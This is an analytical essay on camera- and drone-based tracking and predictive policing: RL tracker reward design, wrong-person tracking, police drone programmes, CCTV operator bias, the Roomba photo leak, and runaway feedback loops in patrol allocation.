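The clipping factor is 1 if the whole target is in the frame and 0.3 if an edge cuts off part of it. *P* is a penalty of 0.01 for moving the camera, which discourages jitter. If the target is out of the frame, the reward is −10.

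In the most varied scenes, the target typically filled 27 per cent of the picture and scored about 0.86 for centring in each direction, which gives a reward of roughly 0.2 a step. Losing the target therefore cancels the reward from about 50 steps. As long as the camera can keep the target whole and centred, doubling the target's share of the picture doubles the reward, which encourages zooming in.

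Eagle has a list of objects to track and a list of objects to ignore. When it tracks vehicles, the second list may include buildings, trees and people. Ignored objects earn no reward, but the camera still films them, including the people. If several objects on the first list are present, the network follows the one with the highest expected future reward. Under this formula, that should often be something large, near and easy to keep in the frame.

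In simulated scenes with varied backgrounds, trees and people, Eagle kept the vehicle it was tracking in view 99.2 per cent of the time, while a conventional chain did so 75.4 per cent of the time. Eagle had the advantage of training in the same simulator. When Sandha and colleagues trained it against a single background, it kept the vehicle in view 99.6 per cent of the time there but only 8.5 per cent in the varied scenes. The finished network is tiny by present standards, working from grey images 120 pixels square and making 33 decisions a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. Even in 2023, few people would have lacked the money or computing power to use it.

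One version of Eagle takes an extra input that sets whether it follows a vehicle or a person. In scenes with both, it kept the vehicle in view 88.7 per cent of the time when the input was 0, and the person 83.6 per cent of the time when the input was 1. An operator could therefore make a traffic camera follow pedestrians by changing a single digit, and the camera would look the same to people on the street.

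Simulated targets usually move at random, which makes them easier to follow than someone trying to get away. AD-VAT, a method that Fangwei Zhong and colleagues first published in 2019, trains the target as well as the tracker. The tracker earns reward for keeping the target in position and the target earns reward for escaping, so each gets harder practice as the other improves. By design, the target also receives the tracker's camera images and actions, while the tracker has only its own camera. This training is meant to make the tracker more robust, but it can also make it harder to evade for people who don't want to be followed. Ducking behind a van may work against a simple tracker, but a tracker trained this way may have practised against similar moves thousands of times.

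*BindAdapt* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted several such trackers to PTZ cameras and ran them on the same episodes. AD-VAT+, a later version of AD-VAT, was on the right person 66.5 per cent of the time and on a wrong person 10.9 per cent. OA-VAT, a 2026 tracker that plans how to recover a target after something has blocked the view, was on the right person 72.8 per cent of the time and on a wrong person 7.8 per cent. These episodes were deliberately difficult, so the figures are not comparable with Eagle's.

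### Following a description

Someone has to show most of these trackers whom to follow, usually by drawing a box around a person on the screen. In 2025 and 2026, researchers developed vision-language-action models that follow a person described in words. These models take camera images and an instruction, such as "follow the woman in the green coat", and produce the next movement of a ground robot or drone. The same network identifies the person and decides how to keep her in view.

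An operator can draw a box only around someone already on the screen, but can base a description on a witness's account, a rumour or a list. If the description fits several people, the model in effect chooses which one to follow. Eagle could follow only the categories it was trained on, but a model that takes ordinary language as input may accept categories nobody planned for, such as people in religious dress or people with walking sticks.

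Li and colleagues discuss models of this kind mainly for robot arms and navigation, but their cautions apply here too. A language-guided model may reach a confident conclusion about something it has not seen, and its results can change with the wording of the instruction or the version of the model. A large model can also take so long to decide that the woman in the green coat may have turned a corner. Li and colleagues found no reported tests on physical machines for the four language-guided systems in their comparison.

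A tracking system that uses drones must also choose how high to fly them. A high drone covers a wide area but captures people as only a few pixels, while a lower one captures more detail over less ground. If the description mentions a green coat, the drone has to fly low enough for its images to show coats, and they will show everybody else's too. Several drones can split the work. In one design that Li and colleagues describe, some drones descend over high-priority places while others keep watch over the rest. In another design, drones turned to recover targets that had left their field of view, and its developers tested this in real flights without communication.

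### When the camera follows the wrong person

A tracker can keep a steady, high-confidence box around the wrong person. This typically happens when two people cross paths. The tracker stores a record of its target's appearance and updates it as the light and the target's pose change. If it mistakes a few images of a look-alike for the target, it adds them to that record and then selects the look-alike over the target.

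Wu and colleagues tested eight existing trackers on 480 episodes that they rendered as pan-tilt-zoom views from panoramic recordings. All eight used the same program to steer the camera. The trackers followed the wrong person 8.1 to 14.6 per cent of the time. These are minimum figures, because moments that the researchers could not label with certainty count as neither right nor wrong. But every episode included a difficulty. In 120 the target was briefly hidden, in 180 a similar-looking person appeared, and in 180 the target was out of view for a long time. The rates would probably be lower on an ordinary street.

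Much of the trouble came from timing. A system can run a slower, more careful identity check, but the tracker's memory keeps changing while it waits for the result. The researchers varied only when the result of one fixed check arrived, across 243 crossings. When it arrived a second before the crossing, the tracker kept the right person for the next two seconds in 94.2 per cent of cases, compared with 56.8 per cent when it arrived a second after. The check was just as accurate, but by then the tracker might already have stored the look-alike in its memory.

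BindAdapt therefore plans the camera's movements and its computing together. Each action combines one of six camera movements, one of four operations (ordinary tracking, an identity check, a search of a wide view, or waiting) and one of two starting times, which makes 48 in all. A neural network predicts when each result would arrive and whom the tracker would then be following. The planner compares sequences of actions over the next two seconds, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again when something new happens. It minimises this loss:

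*ℓ = Σⱼ dⱼ × (4wⱼ + uⱼ)*

Here *dⱼ* is the length of moment *j*. *wⱼ* is 1 if the tracker's box is on a wrong person and 0 otherwise. *uⱼ* is 1 if the tracker has lost track, meaning that its box is on nobody identifiable or it has no box, and 0 otherwise. For future moments, the planner replaces *wⱼ* and *uⱼ* with predicted probabilities. A second on a wrong person therefore adds as much to the loss as four seconds of lost track. Suppose one plan has a 20 per cent chance of following a wrong person and a 10 per cent chance of losing track, while another has a 5 per cent chance of following a wrong person and a 50 per cent chance of losing track. The planner chooses the second because its loss is 0.7 a second rather than 0.9, although it would be on the right person only 45 per cent of the time instead of 70.

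Wu and colleagues compared BindAdapt with the strongest alternative they tested, which used the same tracker with a different scheduler. They added half a second of delay to make the test harder.

| | Best alternative | BindAdapt |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the right person | 75.2% | 82.3% |
| Time on a wrong person | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Time on the right person, short occlusions | 86.2% | 90.2% |
| Time on the right person, similar people | 79.2% | 85.4% |
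| Time on the right person, long absences | 63.9% | 73.9% |

Without the artificial delay, BindAdapt still spent 4.1 percentage points more time on the right person. On a real PTZ camera, in 20 scripted two-person scenes run three times each, time on the right person rose from 74.8 to 80.3 per cent and time on the wrong person fell from 8.8 to 5.6 per cent. This is good evidence that the method works outside a simulator, though each scene had only one wrong person to follow.

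Cutting wrong-person time by two fifths benefits a passer-by who resembles the target, because there is less footage of them under somebody else's label. On a police drone, it might also keep an officer from stopping the wrong person. But the weight of 4 reflects how much the mistake harms tracking, and the loss has no term for harm to the person followed. The loss is the same for ten seconds on one stranger as for one second on each of ten, and it doesn't change if the camera has zoomed in on the stranger's face or if the stranger was walking into a clinic.

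An operator who cared more about passers-by could raise the penalty weight. Wu and colleagues tried values from 1 to 8 and found that time on the right person changed by at most 0.7 points, so raising it would barely affect the operator's tracking. The test did not measure how much a heavier penalty would help passers-by.

The loss also includes no penalty for observing people the camera isn't following. A search of a wide view may take in a crowd, and the only penalty is for the time, movement and computing it uses. To avoid confusing the target with others, the system keeps up to six hypotheses about who might be whom, which requires it to analyse the people nearby more closely. It relies heavily on each person's distinctive features. When the researchers withheld these cues, time on the right person fell to 41.3 per cent.

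The target may not want to be followed either. This loss has no penalty for following the right person, however long the tracking lasts. Each second that person is out of view adds at least 1 to the loss, which favors continuing to search over giving up. The largest improvement in the table is for long absences. Whether that is welcome depends on whether the target is a lost child or someone walking home from a protest, but the loss is the same for both.

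Wu and colleagues also calculated how much better a tracker could do. An ideal planner that knew in advance how each available action would turn out would track the right person 87.9 per cent of the time. This would rise to 94.1 per cent if its computing took no time, and to 98 per cent if it could also see the whole panorama at once. An operator who wants fewer cases of mistaken identity therefore has a legitimate reason to buy faster computers and to film everyone in the square.

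## Whom do police drones and camera networks watch, and what harm has followed?

People steered street cameras long before software did, and their choices are a baseline for judging what machines do now. Norris and Armstrong, in *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*, studied three British control rooms between May 1995 and April 1996. One served a big city centre, one an affluent county town and one a poor inner-city high street. An observer shadowed 25 operators for 592 hours and logged 888 cases of "targeted surveillance", in which an operator watched a person or group for more than a minute or responded to an outside request, such as one from the police.

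The main person under surveillance was male in 93 per cent of cases, a teenager in 39 per cent and black in 31 per cent. Norris and Armstrong estimate that operators targeted black people one and a half to two and a half times as often as expected from their share of the local population. The comparison is rough because the people on a shopping street at midnight are not a cross-section of local residents.

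The reasons for watching are better evidence of bias, because they depend less on who happened to be in the street. In 36 per cent of surveillances the observer could find no obvious reason, as the person was neither behaving suspiciously nor known to the operator as an offender. The figure was 68 per cent for black people and 35 per cent for white people, and 65 per cent for teenagers and 21 per cent for people over 30. These group figures seem to leave out cases in which the observer identified nobody, so they run higher than the overall one. Hoods and baseball caps attracted attention, partly because operators assumed that anyone who covered their face was hiding from the camera. In one case, two operators saw a young black man exchange a slip of paper and a high-five with a friend, and suspected a drug deal. They followed him to a clothes shop and trained a camera on the door in case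 he ran out with stolen goods, but it turned out that he worked there.

These suspicions seldom led to arrests. Black people accounted for 32 per cent of targeted surveillance but 9 per cent of arrests, and teenagers for 39 per cent of surveillance but 18 per cent of arrests. Arrests are an imperfect measure of whether the suspicions were justified, because they also depend on what the police choose to act on. Women were the main subject of only 7 per cent of surveillances, and operators watched them for voyeuristic reasons five times as often as to protect them. One night, operators and police officers watched a man hit a woman during a street argument. By the end, six men were booing and cheering at the screen, and none of them sent help.

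Some of the bias was policy at the inner-city site, where the police officer who set up the scheme told both shifts that black youths were the priority target. The operators then largely ignored most of their cameras and concentrated on a junction where black teenagers changed buses after school. A tracker that follows only movement would not select people by their caps or race, but one that follows a description typed by an operator would apply whatever suspicion the operator had for as long as it ran.

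### What the drones do by themselves

Lipton (2026), writing for the digital-rights group EFF in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*, reported that over 1,000 US public safety agencies held federal waivers by February 2026 that let a pilot fly a drone out of sight, such as across a city from a desk. Regulators granted 976 of these waivers from 2018 to April 2025. They then simplified the process and issued more in the next ten months than in the previous seven years.

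An agency can hold a waiver without running a drone programme, and some of the holders are fire departments. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide for police from a US centre that evaluates criminal justice technology, reported that only several dozen agencies had such programmes some time after the rules changed. But the established programmes are growing quickly. Los Angeles police made 3,030 drone flights in support of calls between June and December 2025 and passed that total in the first four months of 2026, according to LAist's *LAPD is using drones more than ever to watch crowds during protests* (2026). San Francisco launches drones about 700 times a month, almost three times the previous year's rate, according to KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program*.

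A person still decides on most launches. In Chula Vista, California, which started the first such programme in 2018, a police officer listens to incoming emergency calls and decides whether to send a drone. In Brookhaven, Georgia, an operator runs through a mental checklist and asks a pilot on a roof to launch. CJTTEC also describes autonomous launches, usually triggered by a sensor such as a gunshot detector. Police in Miami Beach were testing a feature that sends a drone to the location broadcast by an officer's body camera, though they flew most flights by hand. Motorola Solutions, which sells software for these programmes, advertises a setting that launches a drone as soon as a high-priority call enters the dispatch system.

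Flock Safety's *Flock Aerodome Software Updates* (2025) describes a feature that lets a drone already in the air follow a vehicle after a single click. The drone matches the vehicle's speed and direction, and predicts the vehicle's path when a building hides it. Whenever the pilot zooms in on a number plate, the system checks it against police lists. According to another Flock Safety page, when a street camera spots a listed plate, the system can prepare a flight to that location for the pilot to approve with a click.

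One pilot can run up to four Flock drones, which hover or follow automated routes when the pilot isn't controlling them. The chief executive of Skydio, another manufacturer, has demonstrated how two officers could run eight drones that track number plates and automatically follow people of interest, according to The Intercept's *LAPD Deployed Drones to Spy on No Kings Protest* (2026). If each officer steers one drone at a time, software steers the other six. These accounts suggest a common division of labour in which a person chooses the subject and software chooses the viewpoints. However, they are mostly sellers' descriptions of what the products can do, and they don't show how often police use each feature.

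### What the police gain

A drone often arrives before a patrol car because it avoids traffic and the officer who launches it may hear the call before anyone dispatches a car. Government Technology's *Drone Cops* analysed Chula Vista's public data and found that drones reached the most urgent calls in about 3.5 minutes on average in 2024, while patrol cars took nearly 8. The two averages may not cover the same calls, however. For instance, pilots keep drones on the ground in bad weather, when driving is also slower.

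The Chula Vista Police Department (2026) gives a much shorter average of 97 seconds, but only for calls where the drone arrived first. These were 17,170 of about 25,000 missions, so the average leaves out nearly a third, probably including many of the slowest flights.

The department also counts 4,629 missions, about 18 per cent of the total, in which a drone made it unnecessary for a patrol officer to attend. That is a saving if the drone saw what mattered, but the count does not show how often an officer at the door would have found something the camera missed. Los Angeles police estimate that drones arriving first could handle about 10 per cent of all calls, but have not yet calculated how much money that would save.

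Police drones can be a great help in individual cases. In 2019, callers in Chula Vista reported a man waving a gun, but the drone's pilot saw him light a cigarette with it before officers reached him. In October 2023, callers gave the wrong location for a burning car with a man inside. The drone's pilot found the car and guided officers to it, and they pulled him out moments before flames engulfed it. The department chose these cases to publicise, so we can't infer from them how often a flight makes such a difference.

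The evidence on missing people is weaker still. The department lists missing-person cases among the calls its drones have assisted with, and Voice of San Diego's *Local Police Departments Won't Shed Much Light on How They're Using Drones* found search-and-rescue missions in flight records from the county. The department's headline figures include 4,138 arrests in which a drone played a role, but not the number of missing people found.

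They also don't include flights that achieved nothing. Jay Stanley, a privacy analyst at the ACLU, a civil liberties group, watched more than three hours of leaked San Francisco police drone footage from a 48-hour period in 2026. On many flights the drone flew around, zoomed in on various things and returned. Stanley accepts that some were training flights and that finding nothing can save an officer a trip. To learn how many flights were useful, someone independent would have to follow them from the call to the outcome, and Stanley wants criminologists or police oversight bodies to do this. An even better test would compare similar calls with and without a drone.

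### Who lives under the flight paths

The magazine WIRED analysed the paths of 10,000 Chula Vista police drone flights made between July 2021 and September 2023. Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024) reports that the analysis found poorer residents appeared in the drones' hundreds of hours of footage far more often than wealthier ones. WIRED could not link about a tenth of the flights to a particular call for service.

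The police replied that the programme gives officers information before they arrive, saves lives and reduces unnecessary contact with the police. They also said that drones answer emergency calls and do not look for suspicious activity at random. Calls probably explain much of the unequal exposure. According to the Chula Vista Police Department's *Drone Program* page, the west of the city makes up about 30 per cent of its area and generates about 70 per cent of its priority calls. That is more than five times as many calls per square mile as in the rest of the city. If drones simply went wherever people called for help, residents of the west would see far more of them.

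This explanation does not make the exposure harmless. A family that never calls the police may live beneath the route to a block where people call every night. The calls are often about minor matters. Government Technology found that nearly 12 per cent of Chula Vista's drone dispatches were for a disturbance involving a person, 6 per cent for mental health evaluations and 5 per cent for domestic violence. The police also choose the launch sites. Brookhaven chose its two sites using maps of calls from the public and of activity that officers had started themselves, so past policing may affect where drones fly next.

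A flight path shows where the drone was but not where its camera was pointing. Sergeant Anthony Molina of the Chula Vista police told Government Technology that residents used to call to ask why a drone had been over their yard. The police could explain that the drone was probably overhead but its camera was focused on a robbery at the mall. The department now points the camera at the horizon by default on the way back. WIRED's result is therefore good evidence that drones flew over some places more than others, but weaker evidence of how closely anyone was filmed.

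Even a drone camera aimed at the horizon records a great deal in a city with tall buildings. The San Francisco videos show people and a Persian carpet inside flats, as well as many private roofs. Stanley concludes from them that pointing the camera forward on the way to a call does not protect privacy. The Appeal's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* describes another of the videos, in which a drone answering a call about a prowler hovers over a young person in headphones alone on a roof.

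People made the main choices that led to this intrusion when they sent the drones and left the cameras recording in transit. Where software flew the route, it may have affected which windows came into view. The leak was a separate harm, caused by how the data was handled later. The videos accidentally streamed onto the open internet through Skydio's website, where two security researchers found them. If the drones had recorded only at the scene of each call, there would have been less footage to leak.

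### Over the protests

On January 31, 2026, Los Angeles police launched drones at least 31 times over a protest against immigration raids. On March 28, they launched drones 32 times over a "No Kings" protest against the Trump administration. John Wiseman, a software engineer who researches flight data, found the flights in records the city published. At the March protest, the drones began circling at 2 p.m., three and a half hours before police ordered the crowd to disperse. Nine of the flights began before the order. Police arrested 75 people that day, 74 of them for failing to disperse.

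The police have given several explanations for flying drones over protests. A lieutenant told The Intercept that the incident commander requests the drones, and that "99 percent of the time" the reason is a crime the commander has reported in progress. The lieutenant said that the police look for specific people and record only when a crime is occurring, but that sometimes the department just wants to see how big a crowd is. The head of the drone programme told the city's police commissioners that flights over peaceful protests were meant to assess the crowd's size and behaviour. According to LAist, that official linked one of the March 28 flights to a report of someone possibly throwing objects.

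The police themselves describe some of the flights as watching people who are not suspected of anything, even if they recorded no footage. Pilots and officers on the ground can watch the live video, and the department keeps any recorded footage indefinitely. Skydio claims the drone model can identify an individual from more than 2,500 feet away. The documented harm is the surveillance itself, since neither outlet reported that anyone had been wrongly identified or punished because of the flights.

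This resulted from the operators' choices, since a commander asked for the drones and officers launched them. There is no sign that software selected the protest or anyone in it. The same is true of the two large Predator drones that federal authorities flew over earlier protests in Los Angeles. 404 Media identified those drones from air traffic control recordings in *DHS Flew Predator Drones Over LA Protests, Audio Shows*.

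### Searching for a person

Police can also search for someone in pictures that a camera network has already taken. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police departments had used Flock cameras at least hundreds of times to look for people rather than vehicles. Police typed descriptions such as "person on skateboard", and some searches included the target's race or signs of their political affiliation.

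An officer chooses the words in such a search, and the software selects the people who match. The officer is therefore responsible for searching by race or politics, but if the description is vague, the software may bring many unconnected people to the attention of the police. This harm comes from later use of the data, since the cameras took the pictures before anyone typed the description, and anyone who passes a camera can appear in a later search.

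Drone dispatches can start from equally vague descriptions. According to The Appeal, flight logs from New Orleans in 2025 include two dispatches of human-piloted drones to a "Black female" causing a "disturbance" on or near Bourbon Street, which is full of bars and rowdy most nights. The description would have fitted many passers-by.

### A vacuum cleaner in the bathroom

In 2020, a development version of iRobot's Roomba J7 robot vacuum photographed a woman sitting on a toilet, and the picture ended up on Facebook. *MIT Technology Review* first reported this in December 2022, after obtaining 15 images that such robots had taken in homes, including one of a young child. According to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet That Was Shared* (2022), iRobot had sent the images to Scale AI, a company that pays workers around the world to label pictures for training AI. Workers in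 Venezuela then reportedly shared them in private groups on Facebook and Discord.

iRobot confirmed that the images came from its robots. It said that these were test machines and that the people using them had signed agreements to send recordings back to the company. As Mozilla's *iRobot Roombas* points out, it is unclear whether those people knew that human beings would look at the recordings. Other members of the household may have signed nothing, and the child certainly could not have given meaningful consent.

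The robot probably chose the path that brought the woman into view, but its task was to clean the floor, which did not require finding her. The picture was therefore most likely a by-product, like those the bedroom robot's camera would collect. The company decided to keep the recordings and send them to contractors, and the workers decided to share them. This later handling caused most of the harm, although avoiding occupied bathrooms or using a cruder sensor would also have prevented it. Malwarebytes' *A private moment, caught by a Roomba, ended up on Facebook* (2023) notes that the worker who shared the picture had been hired to view it and label the objects in it.

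### What a watcher can do with someone's movements

A record of where somebody goes can reveal where they sleep, work and worship, which doctor they see and who they spend the night with. Anyone who has the record can predict where the person will be and wait there. An official can search it for a minor offence and decide whether to enforce the law, and someone unscrupulous can threaten to show it to the person's employer or spouse. The record gives its holder power even if they never use it, because a person who knows about it has to consider what the holder might do.

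The person being watched also usually can't answer an operator's suspicions. Norris and Armstrong describe an operator who saw a young black man in a convertible talking to a white woman, assumed that he was a drug dealer and phoned the police controller. The controller checked the man's number plate and replied that the driver was "of police interest". The man drove away eight minutes later without knowing that anyone had discussed him, so he had no chance to correct the suspicion if it was wrong.

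In San Francisco in 2026, a police drone similarly followed a car with two men in it as they drove around the city, and zoomed in through the sunroof until the passenger's lap and phone screen were clearly visible. The men parked, took a basketball out of the boot and went to play. The police had logged the flight as an investigation of a suspicious person in a vehicle. Stanley admits starting to find the men suspicious too while watching the video.

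Following that car from the ground would have taken officers and at least one vehicle, and the men might have noticed. Labour costs used to limit how many people the police could follow for little reason. A drone that follows a car after one click removes much of that limit, even if an officer still chooses every car. The largest effect of automation so far is probably that officers can carry out their own choices with far less labour.

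Stanley argues that drones will discourage people from doing things they have every right to do, because people who know that one may be overhead will eventually behave outdoors as if the police were always watching. This prediction is plausible, but the footage can't be used to test it. Stanley noticed that nobody in the videos looked up or seemed aware of the drone, and people can't be deterred by a flight they don't know about. Any effect would have to come from what they have heard about the programme.

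The Los Angeles protests don't show whether drones keep people away either. Tens of thousands of people came to the March protest, two months after drones flew over the January one, so the flights did not deter everybody. But The Intercept did not report the flights until April, so protesters in March may not have known about them, and nobody can count the people who stayed at home. Immigrants who fear deportation may have more reason to stay away than other protesters, and activists in Los Angeles have warned that police technology could help federal agents identify them.

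Norris and Armstrong argue that law-abiding young people who are followed by cameras get the message that they don't belong in a city centre. They illustrate this with two imagined youths and did not interview the people the operators had followed. A good test of whether police drones deter lawful conduct would compare attendance at protests, clinics or mosques before and after people learned of a drone programme, and make the same comparison in similar cities without one. Until somebody does this, the evidence either way is weak.

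### How much did the machines choose?

Few of these harms resulted from a machine's own choice of what to observe. Officers chose which protests to watch, which terms to search and where most of the drones went, while companies and their contractors let private images leak.

The closest case is Flock's Condor cameras, pan-tilt-zoom cameras designed to follow people. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reports that an operator can set them to zoom in on faces automatically. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* (2026), the reporters describe watching the cameras zoom in on a woman walking her dog and film children on playground swings. Software may have chosen those close-ups, but the cameras can also be steered by hand, and the reporters do not say which mode they were in. The reporters could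 watch only because Flock had left the live video and controls of at least 60 cameras, along with 30 days of recordings, open to anyone on the internet, a security failure unrelated to where the cameras pointed.

Cases are scarce partly because of how flights are recorded. Flight logs usually give a route and a reason for the flight, and even the reason can be unhelpful. One San Francisco log listed a welfare check as a criminal investigation. The logs that cities publish are not designed to show who or what pointed the camera at a particular window. To find out, an investigator would need a record of every turn and zoom that shows whether a person or the software made it.

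## What happens when past observations decide where to look next?

A police patrol records offences only where it goes. If the police use those records to decide where it goes next, places it has visited often will look worse than places it has neglected, even if people behave the same in both. This feedback loop can arise in any system that chooses its observations and learns from them, such as a camera that turns towards corners where it has detected something before. Most of the research concerns predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to recommend where officers should patrol.

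### Two districts and one patrol

Suppose a city has 60 recorded incidents in Northside and 40 in Southside, and sends its only patrol to one of the two each day. The true incident rates are equal. Wherever the patrol goes, it finds an incident on one visit in ten and adds it to the record.

If the patrol always goes to the district with the higher count, it goes to Northside every day. After 1,000 days the counts should be about 160 to 40. Southside's count never grows because nobody is there to add to it, and the police could easily mistake the widening gap for proof that they had chosen well.

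Choosing at random in proportion to the counts preserves the head start, though it seems fairer. If Northside has 60 of the 100 recorded incidents, the next incident makes its share 61/101 with probability 0.6 or 60/101 with probability 0.4, so its expected share is still 0.6. The same holds at every later step, so on average Northside keeps 60 per cent of both the record and the patrols indefinitely.

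Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this process as an urn of red balls for Northside and black balls for Southside. The police draw a ball to decide where to go, then put it back. If the patrol finds an incident, they add another ball of the same colour. When the true rates are equal, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black, the share will usually settle between 0.50 and 0.69, and Southside has about a 2 per cent chance of ending up with more patrols than Northside. If it starts with 6 and 4, that chance is 25 per cent, because the first few finds matter much more. In both cases, the police almost never learn that the districts have the same rate.

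Ensign and colleagues prove that if one district's true rate is even slightly higher, the share of patrols that the proportional rule sends there tends to 100 per cent. In their example, the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, which would justify a split of about 48 to 52.

That result describes what happens eventually, which can take a very long time. If Southside had the 11 per cent rate but started behind, 40 to 60, it would typically need about 65,000 visits to draw level, or nearly 180 years of daily patrols. When rates are this close, the persistence of an old error is a more practical danger than the runaway. A larger difference in rates speeds up the runaway, and so does discarding old records, because a growing archive then no longer dilutes the new finds.

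Ensign and colleagues tested a version of the urn model in which each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after every round. They used figures from Oakland, California, where the busiest region had 609 recorded drug incidents and the next busiest had 379. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to the busiest region. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share sent there converged to 100 per cent.

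Chapman, Grylls and colleagues, in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, argue that the choice of model can create a feedback loop even without biased data. In one of their simulations, crimes were spread evenly at random, yet clear hotspots had formed after 48 days. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, question whether the model caused the hotspots. Only ten regions received police each day, so some would have gone unwatched however the model ranked them. The hotspots also did not form when Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback.

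### Discounting what the patrol was likely to find

Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the incidents that the patrol finds. The chance of discarding an incident equals the chance that the patrol goes to that district. At 60 to 40, the patrol goes to Northside with probability 0.6, and the police keep 40 per cent of what it finds there. It goes to Southside with probability 0.4, and they keep 60 per cent. Both products are 0.24, so two districts with equal rates gain new records equally fast. If the rates were 10 and 11 per cent, new records would arrive in the ratio 10 to 11.

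This is how the record would look on average after 1,000 visits, starting from 60 and 40 with equal true rates:

| Rule for choosing the district | Northside | Southside | Northside's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the higher count | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| In proportion to the counts | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| In proportion, with the correction | 84 | 64 | 57% |
| By tossing a coin | 110 | 90 | 55% |

The correction works slowly here because it discards about half of the incidents the police find. Statisticians can avoid this loss by keeping every incident and giving it less weight the more likely the visit was. But neither method works if the patrol always goes to the area with the higher count. That patrol is certain to visit Northside, so the police would discard everything it found there and still learn nothing about Southside.

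Reports from residents help because people can call the police from a district that no patrol has visited. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. By their formula, if reports and patrol finds carry equal weight, the busiest Oakland region would get about 60 per cent of patrols instead of the justified 56.7, a small error compared with sending every patrol there.

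The formula assumes that residents everywhere report the same fraction of crimes. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and others in which reporting rates differed between districts. The software predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes, regardless of how much crime occurred there. Ensign and colleagues accept that their correction might fail too if the crimes residents report and the crimes police find do not follow the true rates.

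### The Oakland simulation

PredPol, one of the first commercial predictive policing programs, divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and estimates a crime rate for each:

*λ(t) = μ + Σᵢ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))*

Here *μ* is the box's background rate, and each recorded crime at an earlier time *tᵢ* temporarily raises the rate above it. *θ* sets the size of the increase and *ω* sets how fast it fades. The police receive a map of the boxes with the highest rates. The formula has no term for whether an officer was there to see the crime.

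In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran this algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records. To estimate where people used drugs, they combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but recorded drug arrests were about 200 times more common in the mostly non-white, poor areas around West Oakland and International Boulevard than elsewhere.

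For each day of 2011, Lum and Isaac recorded which places the algorithm would have flagged. It would have targeted black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The algorithm reproduced a bias already in the records, before any feedback loop had begun.

They then added the feedback loop by assuming that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into the algorithm. The predicted rate in targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20 per cent is an assumption, the simulation can show what follows if officers find more crime where they patrol, but not how much more they find.

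PredPol told Mic that it does not predict drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison, and that steering patrols would make even representative records unrepresentative. The point about patrols is right for crimes that officers discover themselves, but much less clear for burglary, which victims usually report whether or not a patrol is nearby.

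### The Los Angeles experiment

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses data from a field experiment in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers in a division received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had spare time. The map was drawn by either an algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the algorithm learned from reported crimes, not arrests.

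The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days. In the Southwest division, for example, black people accounted for 66 per cent of arrests on analyst days and 67 per cent on algorithm days. Total arrests did not rise significantly in any division. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime, and the number of arrests per crime was similar or lower.

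This is good evidence that switching from the analysts' maps to the algorithm's did not cause a large, immediate change in who was arrested across a division. But the boxes accounted for only about 3 per cent of arrests on analyst days and 6 per cent on algorithm days, so even a large change inside them would barely change the division's totals. Inside the Southwest boxes, the black share of arrests was 70 per cent on analyst days and 76 per cent on algorithm days. There were only 310 arrests in all, so these figures are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of about 17 percentage points.

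The design was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions, presumably using the same crime records. If algorithm days had gradually distorted those records, the analysts' maps would have been distorted too, and the comparison would have missed it. The experiment could not show whether the analysts' own choices were fair. Brantingham and colleagues note that they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest, and that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or discretionary offences. They disclose in the journal version that two of them co-founded PredPol and were its directors.

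### When a patrol lowers the count

A patrol can also prevent crime, which may reverse the loop. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of over a million people that changed the crimes it fed into PredPol in November 2019. The program kept calculating the old boxes after officers stopped receiving them, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that they were not.

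Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, the map areas the software picks for patrol, when officers were given the box. The evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose was weaker. If the software learns from burglaries, a patrol that deters burglars lowers the box's count and makes the next patrol less likely. If it learns from traffic offences, officers raise the count by being there to notice them, which makes another patrol more likely. An operator can therefore weaken this feedback loop considerably by choosing which events the system counts.

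That choice does not make the patrols fair. Jabri found that they widened the racial gap in arrests for serious violent crime, because arrests of white people fell. They also widened the gap in arrests arising from traffic incidents, apparently because arrests of black people rose. These findings do not contradict the Los Angeles experiment, which compared one map with another across whole divisions, whereas Jabri compared patrolled boxes with unpatrolled ones.

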